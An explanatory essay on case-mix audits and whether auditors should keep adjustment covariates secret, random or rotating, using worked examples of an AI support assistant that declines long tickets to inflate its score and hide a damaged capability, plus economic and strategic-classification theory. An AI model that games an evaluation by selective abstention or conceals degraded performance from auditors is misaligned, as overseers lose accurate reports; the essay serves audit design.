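# Secret and Randomized Covariates in Case-Mix Audits

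## How a case-mix audit works and how a system can select around it

A case-mix audit adjusts a performance score for the difficulty of the cases behind it. In health care, for example, a hospital that admits sicker patients will have more deaths even if its doctors are just as good, so regulators compare its death rate with the rate expected for patients like its own. The same correction suits any system scored on how many inputs it handles well, such as a coding agent or a customer-support assistant. It matters most when the system is allowed to turn inputs away, because the system can then raise its score without becoming more skilled, by taking the easy inputs and leaving the hard ones to others.

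Auditors correct for case mix using recorded features of the inputs, such as a patient's age or a support ticket's topic. The features they use are called the audit covariates. A developer who knows which features are on the list can tune a system to pick easy inputs by a feature that isn't, and the correction will not account for that selection. One suggested remedy is for auditors to keep the list secret, choose it at random, or keep changing it.

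### Declining inputs

A system is often right to decline a case, since a wrong answer can do more harm than handing the case to a person. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, sets out the usual formal version. The model assigns each input a confidence score, makes a prediction if the score is above a threshold, and abstains if it is below. Coverage, or the attempt rate, is the share of inputs for which the model makes a prediction, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs. A stricter threshold lowers both selective risk and coverage.

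Choosing which problems to answer can greatly reduce a model's error rate without improving its ability. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early demonstration with language models, declining 30% of the problems cut the error rate on the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%, and declining half cut it to 1.5%.

Declining questions can also change a system's rank. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports the accuracy of fifteen language models on hard factual questions, both over all questions and over attempted questions only. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions. It ranked fourteenth over all questions, with 16.0% correct, but seventh over attempted questions, with 49.6% correct, just ahead of GPT-5.1. Cheng and colleagues point out that scoring only attempted questions gives models a reason to hedge, while plain accuracy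 makes guessing the best strategy.

Companies that sell AI systems face the same choice of denominator. Intercom, a software firm, reports three figures for its support assistant Fin: an involvement rate (in effect an attempt rate), a resolution rate on the conversations where Fin was involved, and an automation rate, which is the product of the two. In mid-2026 the firm stopped counting conversations that Fin never had the chance to answer. Sher, in *Update to Fin performance metrics*, works through a month with 1,000 conversations, of which Fin resolved 250. The resolution rate goes from 33% to 50% under the new definition, and the automation rate stays at 25%. (There is no trick in this. Many of the excluded conversations are ones that Intercom's own customers had told Fin to pass on.)

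Scoring every system on something like the automation rate counts a decline the same as a wrong answer, which defeats the purpose of letting a system decline. The usual compromise is a fixed penalty for each decline, but *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) observes that the right penalty is far from obvious.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI support assistant receives 1,000 tickets, half about billing and half technical, and may decline up to half of them. Within each topic, half the tickets are short and half are long. The assistant solves 90% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones, whatever the topic.

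If the assistant attempts all 1,000 tickets, it solves 450 short ones and 250 long ones and scores 70%. If it attempts only the 500 short tickets, it still solves 450 of them and scores 90%. Its score rises even though it is no better than before and solves 250 fewer tickets.

The simplest safeguard is an attempt-rate check, in which the auditor measures the share of tickets attempted and sets a floor for it. This catches an assistant that declines tickets on a large scale, but it shows only how many tickets were declined, not which ones. The short-tickets-only assistant has an attempt rate of 50%, which the rules allow. An assistant that declined half its tickets by coin flip would have the same attempt rate and a score of 70%. A higher floor leaves less room for selection. With a floor of 80%, the assistant must take 300 long tickets along with the 500 short ones, and its best score is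 75%. With a floor of 90%, its best score is about 72%. However, a higher floor also makes the assistant answer tickets that perhaps should have gone to a person.

Case-mix adjustment goes after the question of which ones. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency behind the country's large public health insurance programmes, uses the term for risk adjustment at the level of the individual patient. The aim, according to CMS's *Risk Adjustment and Risk Stratification Overview*, is to separate the variation in outcomes that reflects quality from the variation that reflects things like age and severity of illness. A common formula, which appears in CMS's *Risk Adjustment* (2017), carries over to success rates as

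adjusted score = (observed success rate ÷ expected success rate) × overall success rate.

Statisticians call this indirect standardization. The observed rate is the share of attempted inputs that the system got right. To find the expected rate, the auditor sorts the attempted inputs into groups by their audited features and takes each group's success rate from a reference period or population. The expected rate is the average of those rates, weighted by each group's share of the attempted inputs. The overall rate is the success rate across the whole reference. A ratio of 1.2 between the observed and expected rates means that the system's success rate was 20% higher than the reference rates would predict for the inputs it attempted.

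The correction can reverse a comparison. In an example from *Indirect Adjustment*, a note by the Dartmouth Atlas, a US project that maps health care by region, 4.1% of older people die in one area and 5.1% in another. The first area has the higher death rate in every age band, and its overall rate is lower only because its residents are younger. Adjusting for age changes the rates to 5.0% in the first area and 4.3% in the second.

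A similar problem arises when comparing AI coding agents. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, examined 7,156 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes and 66.1% of new features, so an agent with a lot of documentation work will look better overall. Devin's overall acceptance rate was much lower than that of OpenAI's Codex (61.6% against 77.9%), but its rate for changes to tests was higher (64.7% against 59.6%). Pinna and colleagues therefore stratify the data, comparing agents only within a task type, though they warn that differences between repositories and users may remain. Their data don't show that the agents choose their work, but uneven assignment is enough to distort the totals.

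In the ticket example, the reference is an earlier period in which the assistant attempted every ticket. The reference success rates are 70% for billing tickets, 70% for technical, 90% for short and 50% for long.

| The assistant attempts | Observed | Expected from topic | Adjusted for topic | Expected from length | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 tickets | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
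| Only the 500 short tickets | 90% | 70% | 90% | 90% | 70% |

An auditor who adjusts for topic finds nothing wrong with the short-tickets-only assistant. Its attempted tickets are still half billing and half technical, so the expected rate is still 70% and the adjusted score is 90 ÷ 70 × 70 = 90%, the same as the raw score. Adjusting for length raises the expected rate to 90% and lowers the adjusted score to 70%.

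The audit's result depends on the reference period. If the auditor had taken the expected rates from a month in which the assistant was already skipping long tickets, both topics would have a reference rate of 90%, and the assistant would look ordinary at 90%. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty, which researchers call the selective labels problem, in which the evaluation data come from the same decision process that is being evaluated.

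### What the right covariates still miss

Even the length-adjusted figure of 70% assumes, as CMS openly states of its formula, that the provider would do just as well, relative to expectation, on the reference population as on the patients it actually had. Suppose an update damages the assistant so that it solves only 20% of long tickets. If it attempts everything, it scores 55%, with or without adjustment. If it attempts only short tickets, its length-adjusted score is still 70%, which does not show the damage. Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021), in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, prove more generally that a hospital's ratio of observed to expected deaths can change with its mix of patients even when the adjustment uses every relevant risk factor and the hospital's death rate within each risk group stays the same.

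A case-mix audit can fail in two ways, and the conditions that Choe and colleagues derive distinguish them. They treat each decline as a missing prediction and ask when an outsider can recover the score the system would have had if it could not decline. This requires that nothing unrecorded influence both the decision to decline and the chance of success, and that every input have some chance of an attempt. In their setting, fresh test data secures the first condition because the evaluator has the whole input. A case-mix auditor has only a handful of covariates. If topic is the only one, the assistant that attempts only short tickets violates the first condition, since length affects both declining and success. Recording length as well satisfies the first condition, but the assistant still never attempts long tickets, so adjustment cannot show how it would do on them.

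The remedy for missing attempts is a forced-attempt sample, a random sample of inputs that the system must handle whether or not it would have chosen them. On 100 such tickets, the damaged assistant would score 55%, with a standard error of about five points. Some customers in the sample would get bad answers as a result. Hiding or shuffling covariates doesn't help with missing attempts, because it addresses only features that influence selection and are missing from the adjustment.

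### Three classes of feature

How far it can help depends on where a feature stands with respect to the auditor.

- Audited features enter the adjustment. Topic is one in the example.
- Measurable but unaudited features are ones that the auditor could record and adjust for, but does not. Length is the obvious case; anyone can count the words in a ticket.
- Unobservable features are ones that the auditor has no means of recording, though the system (or a doctor at the bedside, who sees how ill a patient looks) can act on them.

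Audited and measurable features together make up the covariate pool. An unaudited cue is any feature, measurable or unobservable, that predicts how easy an input is but is not in the adjustment.

CMS's *Risk Adjustment/Stratification Procedures* gives two reasons an auditor might leave out a measurable factor. Collecting every potential risk factor may cost too much, and a model with many predictors tends to fit chance patterns in one sample. It also notes that even a common outcome may require more than 30 cases per factor. At that rate, 1,000 tickets support about thirty features, which is enough for an auditor with a dozen candidates. When the pool of candidates is small and inexpensive to collect, the auditor should adjust for all of them and publish the list, since there is nothing left to hide. There is a case for choosing factors unpredictably only when the pool is larger than one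 audit can handle, for instance because someone has to read and label each ticket.

Unobservable cues are harder to deal with, and language models provide an example. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple linear predictors, called probes, on a model's internal activations before the model began its answer. On competition mathematics problems, the probe's forecasts for two mathematics models correlated at 0.64 with their actual success rates, compared with 0.27 for question length and 0.47 for a predictor built on word frequencies. The signal also differed from human difficulty ratings, so asking experts which questions look hard would not reproduce it. It is strong enough to act on, since routing questions among several models by such forecasts matched the best single model on one benchmark at up to 70% lower cost.

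An auditor who sees only the text cannot adjust for that signal directly. The word-frequency result suggests that some of the signal overlaps with the text, and adjusting for text features would remove that part of the advantage. The signal also weakens as models reason for longer. In another of the tested models, the correlation fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort. The cue's class depends on the auditor's access, since an auditor with the model's weights could train the same probe and measure the cue.

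### Selecting and falsifying

Selecting on an unaudited cue leaves every record true. The assistant skips long tickets, and the log lists each attempted ticket under its correct topic. Falsifying an audited feature can raise the score by the same amount, but it makes some records false. Suppose the auditor adjusts for length, the assistant attempts the 500 short tickets, and the operator's log marks half of them as long. The expected rate drops from 90% to 70%, and the adjusted score returns to 90%.

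The remedies have little in common. Against a false log, the auditor can pull the original tickets and recount the words. That recount would find nothing against an assistant that merely selects, because there is nothing false to find; what helps there is a longer or less predictable list of covariates. Falsification is a live worry wherever the audited party supplies the data, and CMS notes that the most common source for risk-adjustment models is claims data from the measured entities themselves. (Medicare's risk adjustment of payments to private insurers has a long record of trouble on this score.)

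### Secrecy, randomization and rotation

Three measures would make the list harder to select around. People often run them together, but they can come apart.

Secrecy means that the auditor does not disclose the audit covariates. The list may stay the same for years, and it can leak through the scores. If a developer switches an assistant to short tickets and the adjusted score stays at 70%, the developer learns that length is on the list.

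In a randomized audit, the auditor chooses the covariates at random from a pool of features. The subset chosen for an audit is called the draw, and a feature's chance of being in it is its inclusion probability. The pool and the probabilities can be public, as long as nobody outside the audit knows the draw until the system has handled its inputs.

Rotation means changing the covariates from audit to audit. An auditor can choose them randomly and in secret, or follow a published schedule. With a published schedule, the developer can find out which covariates the current audit omits just by checking it.

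Suppose the pool of covariates for the tickets is topic, length, language and hour of arrival, only length predicts success, and each audit draws two of the four at random. Each audit then has a one-half chance of including length. The assistant that attempts only short tickets gets an adjusted score of 70% when length is included and 90% when it isn't, for an average of 80%. An assistant that attempts every ticket scores 70% each time. The random draw therefore halves the average gain from selection but doesn't eliminate it, because adjusting for length only cancels the gain in that audit. Whether the developer stops selecting depends on what further penalty follows.

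Choosing covariates at random causes problems even when no system is gaming the audit. *Statistical profiling of hospital performance using acute coronary syndrome mortality* notes that which hospitals look unusual depends on the variables in the risk model. If those variables are drawn at random, an honest system whose users happen to send it longer tickets can score well in one audit and badly in the next without changing its conduct. Keeping covariates secret also conflicts with an established norm. CMS asks the developers of its quality measures to disclose the whole adjustment method, except for the exact values of coefficients that change often.

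The question is when an auditor should hide, randomize or rotate the covariates it adjusts for. Any such unpredictability makes a score harder for outsiders to check and reproduce, and the auditor could instead publish a fuller list of covariates or force a random sample of attempts.

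## Economic theory of unpredictable checks

The argument for unpredictable checks is almost two centuries old. In his *Constitutional Code* of 1830, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted candidates for the civil service to sit examinations without knowing which part of the syllabus would come up, so that they would have to study all of it. He wrote that this makes "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part" (quoted in Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018, *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*).

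Bevan and Hood (2004), in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, applied the idea to England's National Health Service (NHS), where hospitals and other organisations received star ratings based on targets. In the first two years of the ratings, managers knew the government's priorities but not how it would turn them into stars. During the third year, the regulator published the list of targets, and some people wanted the full formulas published before the year began. Bevan and Hood compared this to putting a sign on every speed camera with its operating hours and the speed that triggers it. They suggested making the weights of the targets unpredictable. They gave the example of a (probably apocryphal) Soviet nail factory that made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. With unpredictable weights, its manager would not have known whether the planners would weigh the nails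 or count them.

Their article is a short editorial and offers no evidence that randomness had worked. They also warn against relying on randomness alone, because managers may come to treat a very unpredictable assessment as a lottery, and because announcing an inspection in advance leads the organisation to examine itself carefully beforehand.

Unlike an exam on randomly chosen chapters, a random case-mix audit needs a separate penalty. A student who skipped the chapter that comes up gets a worse mark than a student who read it. But the support assistant that attempts only short tickets merely loses its unfair gain when the audit adjusts for ticket length, and it keeps that gain in the other audits, so it still benefits on average.

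### How large the penalty must be

Suppose that selecting on some cue raises a system's adjusted score by g points whenever the audit misses it. The cue has inclusion probability p. If it is in the draw, the auditor still has to recognise the selection, for example by noticing that the attempted tickets are much shorter than the incoming ones. Call the chance of that q, the detection power. The audit then catches the system with probability pq, in which case the system loses the gain and pays a penalty F, measured in the same points. On average, selecting on the cue earns

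(1 − pq)g − pqF.

A system that doesn't select earns zero on the same scale. The draw therefore deters selection when

F > g(1 − pq) ÷ (pq).

With a pool of ten features and two in each draw, p is 0.2. If the cue is worth 20 points and the auditor never misses a drawn cue, the penalty must exceed 20 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 80 points. If the detection power is 0.8, it must exceed 20 × 0.84 ÷ 0.16 = 105 points. The required penalty falls quickly as the draw gets larger.

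| Features drawn from a pool of ten | Penalty needed if q = 1 | Penalty needed if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 230 |
| 2 | 80 | 105 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

A score that runs from 0 to 100 can't lose 105 points, so the penalty has to take some other form, such as a cancelled contract, a suspension, or the withdrawal of scores from earlier audits. An auditor who can only publish an adjusted score can't impose such a penalty.

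The formula also assumes that the system keeps its full gain whenever the auditor fails to recognise the selection. This is slightly too pessimistic for a case-mix audit, because adjusting for length removes the gain from short tickets even if nobody proves that the assistant was choosing them. Accounting for this lowers the threshold from 105 points to 100 at a detection power of 0.8.

Wrongly penalising honest systems matters more. Suppose an audit does this 5% of the time. Only the difference between a 16% and a 5% chance of a penalty then discourages selection, so the penalty has to exceed 16.8 ÷ 0.11, or about 153 points. At that level, an honest system would lose an average of between 7 and 8 points per audit to undeserved penalties.

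A system that selects on several cues is more likely to have at least one of them drawn in the audit. If the audit draws two features from a pool of ten, 21 of the 45 possible pairs exclude any given three features, so a system that selects on three cues has at least one drawn with probability 24/45, or about 53%. Suppose the three cues contribute equally to a 20-point gain, the audit removes only the part of the gain that comes from the drawn cues, and the auditor never misses a drawn cue. A penalty of just over 30 points is then enough to make the selection unprofitable on average.

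That lower figure depends on the total gain staying the same. If each cue is worth 10 points by itself, the penalty needed to deter selection is 40 points for any one cue and 45 for all three, so a flat penalty of 42 deters the first but not the second. Because a flat penalty doesn't grow with the number of cues caught, a system that risks it for one cue has reason to select on the others too. An auditor can avoid this by making the penalty rise with the number of cues caught.

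### When a published list does better

If the penalty is below the threshold, a random draw can be worse than a published list. Suppose there are ten cues worth 20 points each, detection is perfect, and the penalty is 60 points for each cue caught. If the audit draws two cues at random, selecting on any of the ten earns 16 points on average and loses 12 in penalties, so a system gains by selecting on all of them. If the two cues are published instead, the audit always cancels the gain from those two, so the system selects only on the other eight.

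The score inflates by the same amount on average under the random draw and the published list, since ten cues at four-fifths of their value add as much as eight cues at full value. But the system turns away hard cases of ten kinds under the random draw, compared with eight under the published list.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, studied the same choice in schools, using police and speeding drivers as a metaphor. If a school announces what will be on an important test, pupils may learn only that. Lazear found that the best policy depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. The school should announce the exact requirements to pupils who find learning difficult, but a vaguer standard works better for those who learn easily. A pupil who struggles with every topic may decide to learn none of them if each one probably won't be tested. Announcing the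 tested topics makes at least those worth learning.

In an audit, the points a system gives up by not selecting correspond to the cost of learning. If the penalty is 80 points and a cue has a one-in-five chance of inclusion, a random draw deters selection only on cues worth less than 20 points. An auditor who can't raise the penalty should therefore check the most valuable cues more often, or always.

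An auditor can also choose a scheme between a fixed list and a draw from the whole pool. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, showed that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional periods of especially heavy surveillance. An auditor could similarly concentrate the checks by drawing two features from an announced group of seven. Each of the seven then has a 2/7 chance of inclusion, and the required penalty falls from 80 to 50 points. The available penalty of 60 is enough to protect all seven, far more than either simpler scheme protects. Adding an eighth feature would raise the required penalty to 60, and selecting would break even.

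| Audit | Cues still worth selecting on, penalty of 60 | Cues still worth selecting on, penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Published list of two | 8 | 8 |
| Two drawn from all ten | 10 | 0 |
| Two drawn from an announced seven | 3 | 3 |
| All ten, published | 0 | 0 |

The features also need not have equal chances of inclusion. Suppose one feature is worth 20 points and nine others are worth 5 points each. With equal chances, the auditor needs a penalty of more than 80 points to deter selection on the large feature. If the large feature has a 47% chance of inclusion and each small one has 17%, the chances still add up to two features per audit, and a penalty of 25 points deters selection on all ten. Setting these chances requires a reasonable estimate of what each feature is worth, which an auditor could get from past data on how well each one predicts success.

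Adjusting openly for all ten features is still better if the auditor can afford it. The required penalty falls to zero with perfect detection and to 5 points with a detection power of 0.8, and honest systems face no uncertainty about which features will be used. By CMS's rule of thumb, ten features need only about 300 cases, so the main obstacle is probably the cost of labelling the cases.

### Features outside the draw

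If a cue is not in the pool, p is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter selection on it. This also limits what a successful draw can achieve, because a system that stops selecting on length may switch to a cue the auditor can't record. If length is worth 20 points and the unrecordable cue is worth 15, the draw changes how the system selects but only lowers its gain from 20 points to 15.

Correlation between features helps the auditor somewhat in detecting selection on a feature that was not drawn. Suppose the draw includes the number of attachments but not ticket length, and the assistant attempts tickets that are on average 0.8 standard deviations shorter than the incoming ones. If the two features have a linear relationship and a correlation of 0.5, the attempted tickets will also have fewer attachments on average, by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 standard deviations. With a sample of 100 attempted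 tickets, the standard error of that average is about 0.1 standard deviations, so the auditor would probably notice the difference.

A correlated feature is more useful for detecting a shift than for correcting the score. If attachments predict success only because they correlate with length, they also predict it only half as well as length does. The adjustment then captures half of the shift at half of the proper weight, so it removes only a quarter of the gain. A selection worth 20 points would still add 15 to the adjusted score. An auditor who detects a shift in a correlated feature should therefore look for the cue behind it.

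### Risk aversion and opaque incentives

So far, only the average penalty has mattered, and the uncertainty has had no effect of its own. But Bentham's candidates might study everything because they dislike gambling on the questions, even when gambling would give them a better result on average. Ederer and colleagues built a model in which uncertainty affects behavior through this dislike.

In the model, a principal hires an agent to do two tasks and can measure performance on both with random error. One task is less burdensome to the agent than the other, by a factor λ, and only the agent knows which one it is. The principal wants effort on both. As one motivating example, Ederer and colleagues cite research on American hospital report cards, which found that the cards encouraged hospitals to avoid sick patients, which they could do because they knew more about their patients than the analysts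 did.

The principal pays according to a linear formula, which sets a rate per unit of measured performance on each task. If the formula is known and weights the tasks equally, the agent puts all of its effort into the task it finds easier. The principal can't correct this by paying more for the harder task, because it doesn't know which task the agent finds harder. Offering a choice of two formulas doesn't help either, because a formula that pays extra for task 2, meant for agents who find task 2 hard, is even more attractive to agents who find it easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of known linear formulas can get both types of agent to work on both tasks.

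In their alternative, the principal announces two formulas, one that favours task 1 and one that favours task 2, and flips a coin to decide which applies. The agent chooses how to work without knowing the result. An agent who does only task 1 will be paid well or badly depending on the coin, while an agent who does equal amounts of both will be paid the same either way. A risk-averse agent therefore balances the two tasks to insure against the flip.

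How well this works depends on how much the agent dislikes risk. Suppose the harder task takes 1.2 times as much effort, and only one of the two tasks is paid, at a rate of 1, with the coin deciding which. The formulas of Ederer and colleagues then give these efforts.

| Risk aversion | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 0.50 | 0 |

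When the agent's risk aversion is below about 0.4, it ignores the harder task, just as it would if the principal had announced equal weights.

The coin flip also has a cost. A risk-averse agent needs higher pay to accept the gamble, and sometimes the more balanced work isn't worth it. Ederer and colleagues show that a transparent formula is better for the principal under any of three conditions:

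- The agent has no relevant private information. Either the principal knows which task the agent finds easier, and can simply pay more for the other one, or the tasks are equally easy.
- The agent is not risk-averse enough for the coin flip to produce effort on both tasks.
- The principal's need for balance is no stronger than the agent's preference between the tasks.

The coin flip does best when the agent only slightly prefers one task to the other, when the agent is very risk-averse, or when the errors in measuring the two tasks are small or highly correlated. In these cases the principal can do almost as well as if it knew which task the agent found easier.

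An extension to many tasks, in which the principal rewards a random subset of them, is closer to a draw of audit covariates. A smaller subset makes the agent's efforts more balanced but makes its pay depend more on chance. Lazear assumed that a test can cover only some topics, but Ederer and colleagues found that uncertainty about the weights can be worthwhile even if the principal can measure and reward everything. This is a point against always preferring the full published list. The result doesn't carry over easily to the case-mix audit above, because a complete adjustment removes the gain from selecting on any feature in the pool and so leaves no imbalance for uncertainty to correct.

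### Systems trained on average reward

Many AI systems are trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns more reward. The standard aim is to maximise average reward. A one-in-five chance of losing 100 points has the same average as a certain loss of 20 points, so both should deter the system equally. Ederer and colleagues state that a risk-neutral agent reacts to the coin flip as it would to known, equal weights. Their paper is about people and organisations, so applying the result to AI systems is an inference. If it holds, uncertainty itself does not add deterrence for such a system.

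A random draw can still be useful for a different reason: it spreads a limited number of checks across the whole pool, so every feature carries some expected penalty. All the results derived from the deterrence condition apply to a risk-neutral system. So does the condition's main drawback, that the penalty has to be large, and the auditor can't rely on risk aversion to make up for a small one.

The developer may be more cautious than the system. A small company whose income depends on one certificate has good reason to fear even an unlikely penalty, and it can train its system not to select, or to avoid risky behaviour in general. The model of Ederer and colleagues would fit that company reasonably well. A large company with many products could treat an occasional penalty as a routine expense.

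Experience can also mislead a developer. With an inclusion probability of 0.2 and a detection power of 0.8, a system that selects has a 42% chance of getting through five audits without a penalty. A developer who judges the audit by results alone might conclude that it is harmless. Publishing the inclusion probabilities and the penalty would make this mistake less likely without weakening deterrence.

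Prizes for reaching a certain score can also encourage assistants to gamble on the draw. Suppose a contract goes only to assistants that score at least 85%. An assistant that attempts every ticket scores 70% and never wins. One that attempts only short tickets wins whenever length is not in the draw, which is four times in five. If the audit catches it and there is no further penalty, it is no worse off than if it had attempted every ticket. This is close to the lottery-playing that Bevan and Hood worried about, but it doesn't require fatalism because gambling is the better choice.

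One variant in the work of Ederer and colleagues should affect even a risk-neutral system. The principal picks the pay formula after seeing how the agent performed, instead of flipping a coin. The more the agent has concentrated on one task, the less likely that task is to be the well-paid one, so concentrating lowers the agent's average pay.

An auditor could do something similar by checking all ten features on a small sample of tickets, then labelling the rest only for the two features on which attempted and incoming tickets differ most. If this raised the chance of checking a gamed feature from 20% to 60%, the required penalty would fall from 80 points to about 13. But an auditor who chooses covariates after seeing the data has more room to choose unfairly.

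### What an auditor can learn from a selected sample

Sometimes the auditor can tolerate selection and adjust for it. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) asked whether an evaluator learns more from random results or from the best results out of a larger set. In one of their examples, exam candidates choose which questions to answer. In the paper, one kind of evidence is more accurate than another if, for the same chance of passing a weak candidate, it gives a lower chance of failing a strong one.

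A candidate's best result can be more accurate evidence of ability than a result chosen at random. In the simplest version of the model, each result is the candidate's ability plus random noise, and the evaluator sees one result. If the noise is normally distributed, very high values are rare, so the best of several results tends to fall within a narrow range. The best of eight has a standard deviation 0.61 times that of a single random result. On average, it overstates ability by about 1.4 times the standard deviation of a single random result, but an evaluator who knows that it is the best of eight can subtract that amount.

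With exponential noise, which produces more extreme high values, the best of eight results varies 1.24 times as much as a single one, and selection makes the evidence worse. The Gumbel distribution lies between the two, and with it selection raises the results by a fixed amount and changes nothing else.

An auditor who knows how a system chooses its inputs may be able to correct for the choice without matching every cue, which is a reason to ask developers how their systems decide what to decline. But the correction depends on the accuracy of their answer. For example, an evaluator who thinks a result is the best of two when it is the best of eight will overestimate the candidate.

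The form of selection also matters. Di Tillio and colleagues found that showing the evaluator only the results above some level makes the evidence worse, even when the noise is normally distributed. An AI system that attempts an input only when its confidence passes a threshold looks more like this case than like a candidate picking the best of eight, although the system selects on predicted success, not on results.

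The favourable examples also assume that ability raises every result by the same amount, so that performance on easy questions is informative about performance on hard ones. The damaged assistant breaks that assumption because it got worse only at long tickets. If it attempts only short tickets, the auditor can't detect the fault, even knowing exactly how the assistant selects them.

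## Strategic classification on hiding a rule

Banks, universities and employers face a version of the auditor's problem. If they explain how they judge applicants, some will game the criteria, but keeping the criteria secret leaves applicants to guess. Computer scientists call this area of study strategic classification. It covers decision rules whose subjects change their behaviour or features in response to the rule.

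The standard model of strategic classification comes from a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters. Podimata's 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, describes it as a game in which the decision-maker moves first. For example, a bank announces a rule that accepts or rejects loan applicants based on their features. Each applicant sees the rule and may alter those features at some cost, but doing so doesn't make them more likely to repay. The bank then applies the rule to the altered features, aiming to make as few errors as possible.

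Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, write the rule as a function f that equals +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. An applicant with features x moves to whichever features u maximise

f(u) − c(x, u),

where c(x, u) is the cost of the move. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so an applicant will pay up to 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

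Suppose credit scores range evenly from 500 to 800, only people with a true score of at least 600 repay their loans, and anyone can add up to 50 points with tricks such as opening extra credit cards. If the bank announces a pass mark of 600, everyone with a true score of at least 550 can pass, so the bank wrongly lends to the one applicant in six whose true score is between 550 and 600. If it announces 650, exactly the people with true scores of at least 600 can pass, and the bank makes no errors, but good borrowers with true scores between 600 and 650 have to use the tricks to get a loan.

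A decision-maker that expects gaming can therefore publish its rule and still be accurate. Podimata reports that Hardt and colleagues showed how to find nearly optimal rules efficiently when the cost of a change is the cost of the new features minus the cost of the old ones. Hardt and colleagues were wary of hiding the rule. They wrote, in a passage that Ghalme and colleagues quote, that "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", because details may leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. Ghalme and colleagues add the example of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring system. Volunteers tried to reconstruct its secret formula by pooling data from the public.

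### How far the model fits an audit

In a case-mix audit, the rule is the adjustment formula, with its list of covariates and its reference rates. The response is the developer's choice of which inputs to attempt. By choosing selectively, the developer raises its adjusted score but loses volume and risks penalties.

The loan model fits audits only loosely. Each loan applicant in the model applies once and knows at most some other people's outcomes. A developer comes back for every audit, sees its own score each time, and can change one thing between audits to see how the score changes. The warning about leaks therefore applies more strongly to audits than to loans.

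The developer also selects cases without changing their features. The loan applicant in the model does change features, and so is closer to an operator who falsifies the log.

Secrecy also affects honest parties differently in the two settings, and this is probably the most important difference. A good borrower with a score of 620 needs to know that the pass mark is 650, or she won't know to raise her score. An honest support assistant attempts its tickets and scores 70% whether or not its developer knows the covariates. Much of the theoretical case against secrecy rests on harm to people like the borrower, so it applies mainly to audits that require honest developers to do something, such as record the length of each ticket.

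### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues studied a firm that trains a rule to withstand gaming but keeps it secret. Applicants see a sample of earlier applicants and the firm's decision on each, use it to guess the rule, and respond to their guess. The price of opacity is the firm's error rate when applicants respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the rule itself.

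Applicants' guess about a secret rule can be nearly right and still lead to many wrong rejections. Suppose the bank keeps its pass mark of 650 secret and applicants believe it is 649. Good borrowers who need extra points stop at 649, so the bank rejects everyone with a true score between 600 and 650. That is a sixth of all applicants, even though the guessed rule and the real one differ on only one score in 300. If applicants instead believe the mark is 651, those who aim for it pass, and the bank loses only the few with true scores between 600 and 601, who think the mark is out of reach.

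| Real pass mark | Mark applicants believe in | Bad borrowers accepted | Good borrowers rejected | Price of opacity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 650 (published) | 0% | 0% | – |
| 650 | 649 | 0% | 16.7% | +16.7 |
| 650 | 651 | 0% | 0.3% | +0.3 |
| 600 | 600 (published) | 16.7% | 0% | – |
| 600 | 599 | 0% | 0% | −16.7 |
| 600 | 601 | 16.3% | 0% | −0.3 |

Secrecy can also reduce errors. Suppose a bank sets its cutoff at a score of 600 without adjusting for gaming. If applicants guess that the cutoff is 599, the bad borrowers who game their scores raise them only to 599 and are rejected, so secrecy eliminates all of the bank's errors.

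Ghalme and colleagues define the enlargement set as the applicants whose outcome depends on whether they respond to the rule or to the guess. They prove that everyone in this set is accepted if the firm publishes its rule and rejected if it doesn't, so in their model secrecy can only turn acceptances into rejections. Secrecy helps the firm if most of the affected applicants are bad borrowers and hurts it if most are good ones.

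Let e be the firm's error rate when it publishes the rule. Secrecy can correct only those errors, so it improves the decision for at most a share e of applicants. If the enlargement set contains more than a share 2e of applicants, secrecy must spoil more decisions than it corrects, and the price of opacity is positive.

In their simulation with normally distributed applicants, keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few earlier decisions. The increase fell to about 30 points and levelled off once applicants had seen about 100 decisions, even though their guesses about the rule were already close to perfect after about 30 decisions.

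Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a lending site, and simulated how applicants would alter six features such as available credit. When applicants knew the rule, it was about as accurate as an ordinary rule was on unaltered data (84%). Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and by about 4 points even when each had 4,096. With few examples, about half of the good applicants whom the firm would have accepted under a published rule were rejected.

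Prosper's data include a social network, so the researchers could simulate applicants who learn about the lending rule from their contacts. One simulated applicant deserved a loan on her true features, but lenders had turned down all but one of her contacts. She guessed the rule poorly, changed her features to fit her guess, and lost the loan.

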